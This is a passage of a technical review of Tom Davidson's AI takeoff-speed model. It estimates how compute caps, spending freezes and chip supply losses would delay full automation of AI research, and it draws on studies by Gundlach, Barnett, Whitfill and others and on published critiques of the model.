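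The assumption that capabilities improve smoothly is the hardest to correct for. Davidson puts the chance of a substantial jump around the human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress at once, at about 6%. He adds about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because of such jumps. A growth cut has little time to work in so short a takeoff. If it makes the takeoff 30% longer, it adds less than four months.

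The length of the delay also depends on what causes the jump. The reviewer wouldn't be shocked if a new prompting trick or architecture took AI rapidly "over the finish line", and a restriction on chips might barely delay that. But if an ability appeared only above a certain size of training run, a limit just below that size could prevent it for as long as the limit lasted.

Davidson's two adjustments roughly cancel out in the middle of the distribution but widen it at both ends. His personal median for takeoff is three years, close to the Monte Carlo's 2.9, but his middle 80% runs from 0.3 to 20 years, compared with 0.8 to 12.5 in the Monte Carlo. The range around a delay should therefore widen too.

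### Whether software loses value when compute shrinks

The model multiplies software by physical compute, so an algorithm that doubles efficiency doubles it for training runs of every size. The reviewer thinks better algorithms help more at larger scale, and would make software an exponent on compute instead of a multiplier.

The evidence is a 2021 study of speech recognition by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol. They compared LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the type behind today's language models. Errors fell faster with compute in transformers (an exponent of 0.197 against 0.167), and the two curves crossed at about 3.5e18 FLOP. Dividing one exponent by the other gives 1.18, so

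LSTM compute / 3.5e18 = (transformer compute / 3.5e18)^1.18

for equal performance. A transformer trained with a million times the crossing-point compute matches an LSTM trained with about 12 million times that amount. Cut the transformer's compute tenfold, and the equivalent LSTM's compute falls 15-fold. Measured in LSTM terms, the cut costs 1.18 OOMs instead of 1.

The extra delay from this depends on how developers recover. If they add chips, each new chip is also worth more, which offsets part of the extra loss. If software has to make up the whole loss, as it would under a cap on compute, the delay is 18% longer.

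The reviewer used the same exponent to extrapolate from today's training runs, at about 1e24 FLOP, to the 1e36 in Davidson's best guess. Over those 12 OOMs, one transition like that from LSTMs to transformers would make algorithms about 150 times more valuable than the model assumes, and three would make them several million times more valuable. With three transitions, a tenfold cut in compute would reduce effective compute by about 1.5 or 1.6 OOMs.

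Newer experiments support the basic claim for language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated this ratio to about 77 at the scale of 2017 training runs. Most of the smaller improvements they tested, such as new activation functions and optimizers, seemed to help equally at every scale.

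They then extended these trends to a typical notable training run of 2023, at 1.3e22 FLOP. They estimated that algorithmic improvements since 2012 had made training about 3,360 times more efficient at that scale, compared with perhaps 20 times at 1e16 FLOP. So each extra OOM of compute multiplied the total efficiency gain by about 2.3 on average. The switch to transformers and a later correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more data accounted for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

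If a developer kept using the same modern algorithm and increased its compute about fourfold a year, its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. A cap on compute would stop that apparent progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Such limits might also make big improvements harder to find, because an idea that greatly improves large training runs can look unremarkable in small ones.

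But the result depends heavily on the comparison. If the baseline is an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, the same developer's algorithm has a constant twofold advantage and isn't improving. Davidson measures effective compute in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and transformers were already standard by then. Among the study's post-2020 improvements, the main one whose benefit grows with scale is a better balance between model size and data, worth about 3.7-fold in 2023. The extra 18% therefore applies only if another breakthrough like the transformer arrives before full automation. The reviewer thinks it's reasonable to expect one every five to ten years.

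The experiments also used models of at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The large multipliers come from extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the difference.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence on the other side. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for each original paper. About half could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter used a negligible number of FLOP. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

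His count leaves out failed experiments and most of the later tests at larger scale, so it understates how much compute researchers used. But researchers short of chips would presumably use them more carefully. Among improvements that used significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend the median would reach 1e24 FLOP by 2028, so a cap could slow future research even if it would not have slowed past research.

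The two studies are compatible, because one concerns the compute needed to discover an algorithm and the other concerns how much the algorithm helps in use. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the original transformer used only 4e19 FLOP, yet the transformer accounts for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly reports that improvements that don't depend on scale produced gains of up to 3.5-fold, but that the most valuable improvements did depend on it. Under a compute cap, researchers might keep finding good ideas at nearly the usual rate but gain less from the best ones. The Full Takeoff Model can represent slower discovery by limiting experiments, but it can't represent discoveries becoming less valuable.

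### A forecast in which compute drives everything

A second model with different assumptions is a useful check. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the "time horizon" defined by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

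In their model, the horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is experiment compute, λ describes how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. When E grows steadily, algorithms settle into growth at λ/β times the same rate. If training and experiment compute grow together, then

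g(horizon) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(compute)

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the algorithm held fixed. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

This holds only if γ stays constant as AI improves. To test that, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where compute varies but training methods barely change. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, and about 95% after they adjusted for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. Their estimate of γ, 0.454, means ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude but only two families, and the gains seem to shrink a little at the top of that range.

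The same framework gives a rate of algorithmic progress by attributing to algorithms the growth in the horizon that compute does not account for. The estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, or 0.55 OOMs. That is faster than the 0.4 OOMs a year in Davidson's slides, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold.

For the forecast, they took OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. They compared this path with one on which compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate:

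| Milestone | Published delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with shrinking gains from compute | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the journey falls after the slowdown begins.

These delays are much longer than the months that a freeze on spending adds to an automated takeoff in Davidson's framework. This is partly because the slowdown starts earlier and the milestones differ, since a one-month time horizon in software isn't full automation. But it is mainly because AI researchers have no role in this model. Experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, so software progress can't accelerate by itself and never becomes fast enough in the final stage to make up a loss quickly.

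If the growth of physical compute is halved, everything after the cut takes twice as long in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. In the baseline from Davidson's slides, spending and hardware together supply 0.5 of the 1.3 OOMs a year. Losing half of that makes takeoff about 24% longer if software keeps its pace. If AI does half of all software research, the first round of feedback raises the increase to about 45%. If the feedback ran its full course, takeoff would take roughly twice as long, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. The two frameworks therefore disagree mainly about whether researchers can keep improving software for a few years without the chips they would otherwise have had.

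Adding human researchers to the time-horizon model changes the result little. By a rough published estimate, halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change the result much more, because their numbers can grow far faster than a company's staff. The time-horizon delays are best read as estimates for the case where experiments are the bottleneck throughout, and they become less plausible the more research AI can do without extra experiments.

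### Published criticism of the model

The model has had little testing against history. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years, or looking for surprising predictions that someone could check by about 2027. The model's outdated starting values are already a reason to trust it less. Even a good match with the past would be weak evidence that it predicts the effects of restrictions correctly, because compute grew rapidly throughout the period.

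#### Hidden links between inputs

One critic who read the code found a connection that matters for anyone changing the training requirement. The code calculates the difficulty of every level of automation from just two inputs, the training requirement and the gap. These are the resulting thresholds, in effective FLOP, for the best guess and for a harder setting with the same 20% threshold:

| Tasks AI can perform | Requirement 1e36, gap 4 OOMs | Requirement 1e39, gap 7 OOMs |
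|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 1e35 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1e31 | 3e30 |
| 6% (wake-up) | 5e30 | 5e29 |

Making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest tasks easier. In a published run with the second setting, wake-up came 2.4 years earlier, although the setting was not supposed to change anything about early AI. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the thresholds below 20% fixed, takeoff at this setting lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson argues in defence that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too.

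The shortcut for simulating smaller training runs is to raise the requirement tenfold and leave the gap alone. This is safe because it moves every threshold by the same factor. Widening the gap to 5 OOMs at the same time is unsafe because it would leave the 20% threshold where it was and lower the wake-up threshold by about a third of an OOM. At 0.4 OOMs a year, wake-up would come roughly ten months earlier, so the restriction would appear to speed up investment.

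The critic's broader objection is that a result from the model applies to the real world only if the inputs vary independently there. For instance, a wider gap normally brings full automation forward, but combined with tighter research bottlenecks and no option of letting AI think for longer, it can make takeoff slower and full automation later. A cap on chips could have similar side effects, such as lowering the returns to software research by leaving fewer experiments to learn from. Changing only one input simulates a policy without such effects, so a serious estimate needs at least one run that includes the most likely ones.

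The critic also thinks it is premature to list the directions of a model's errors before showing that its basic structure resembles the world. This is a fair criticism of the table of simplifications above, whose entries are based on the assumptions that more effective compute leads to more automation and that automation speeds up research. If some other process matters more, even the direction of the error is uncertain.

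#### Trent Kannegieter's review

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five reasons to expect later dates, including poor data, slower economic growth and a loss of chips from Taiwan. On data, Kannegieter argues that AI-written text will pollute the web, and that lawsuits and publishers will restrict what developers can use. Davidson replied that synthetic data might be better than random internet text.

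Davidson conceded the point about economic growth but doubted that correcting his assumptions would matter much unless it delayed wake-up. He thinks the fraction of world output that people invest matters more than the size of that output.

The dispute most relevant to compute concerns the penalty for parallel research. By default, the model raises research input to the power 0.7 before adding it to the total. Kannegieter points out that a study behind this setting estimated only 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. Changing the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 in the playground moved the date of full automation from 2040 to 2045. In a comment on the review, Daniel Kokotajlo reported a difference of two years with aggressive inputs and three with his own.

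Davidson replied that the low estimates partly reflect rising salaries and a falling average quality of researchers as a field grows. His growth rates already describe how fast the number of people could increase, and copies of an AI don't get worse as their number rises. Kokotajlo added that using an assistant to double every researcher's speed isn't the same as doubling the number of researchers, and the penalty shouldn't apply to it.

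Lowering the exponent, which makes the penalty harsher, affects a simulated delay in two opposing ways. It makes lost chips matter less to research. If a restriction removes nine tenths of the research input, research runs at about a fifth of its previous speed with an exponent of 0.7, but at about four fifths with 0.1. A lower exponent also slows progress in general, so each lost OOM takes longer to regain. Determining which effect is larger requires a pair of runs at each setting, with and without the restriction.

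Kannegieter also estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set AI back by 20 months, the time other manufacturers would need to catch up with TSMC. This is a rare published estimate for a sudden loss of chip supply, though it doesn't come from running the model. In the earlier example, the world owns 200 chips and makes 100 a year. If production fell by nine tenths for 20 months, the stock would shrink to about 140 instead of growing to 290, a shortfall of 0.32 OOMs. A halt in chip improvement would add about 0.28. Recovering both would take 18 months at 0.4 OOMs a year, which is close to Kannegieter's figure, but about six months at the 1.3 OOMs a year of an automated takeoff. The 20-month estimate is therefore reasonable for an invasion before AI does much of the research, but too long for a later one.

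### Reporting a result

The example in this checklist is the earlier hand calculation for a freeze on world spending during takeoff.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Model run, published comparison or hand arithmetic | Hand arithmetic |
| Baseline | Version, training requirement, gap and date of full automation | Davidson's slides: gap of 3.5 OOMs, crossed at 1.3 OOMs a year, no calendar date |
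| Input changed | Old and new values, before and after wake-up | Growth of world spending on compute, from 22% a year to zero; wake-up already past |
| Start date | Calendar year, and distance from the 20% milestone | On the day of the milestone |
| Duration | End date, and whether developers can catch up afterwards | Until full automation |
| 20% milestone | Shift in years | None |
| Full automation | Shift in years, and new takeoff length | 0.2 to 0.6 years later; takeoff of 2.9 to 3.3 years instead of 2.7 |
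| Range | What varies between the low and high figures | Whether slower compute growth also slows software; no allowance for deployment lags or scarce data |
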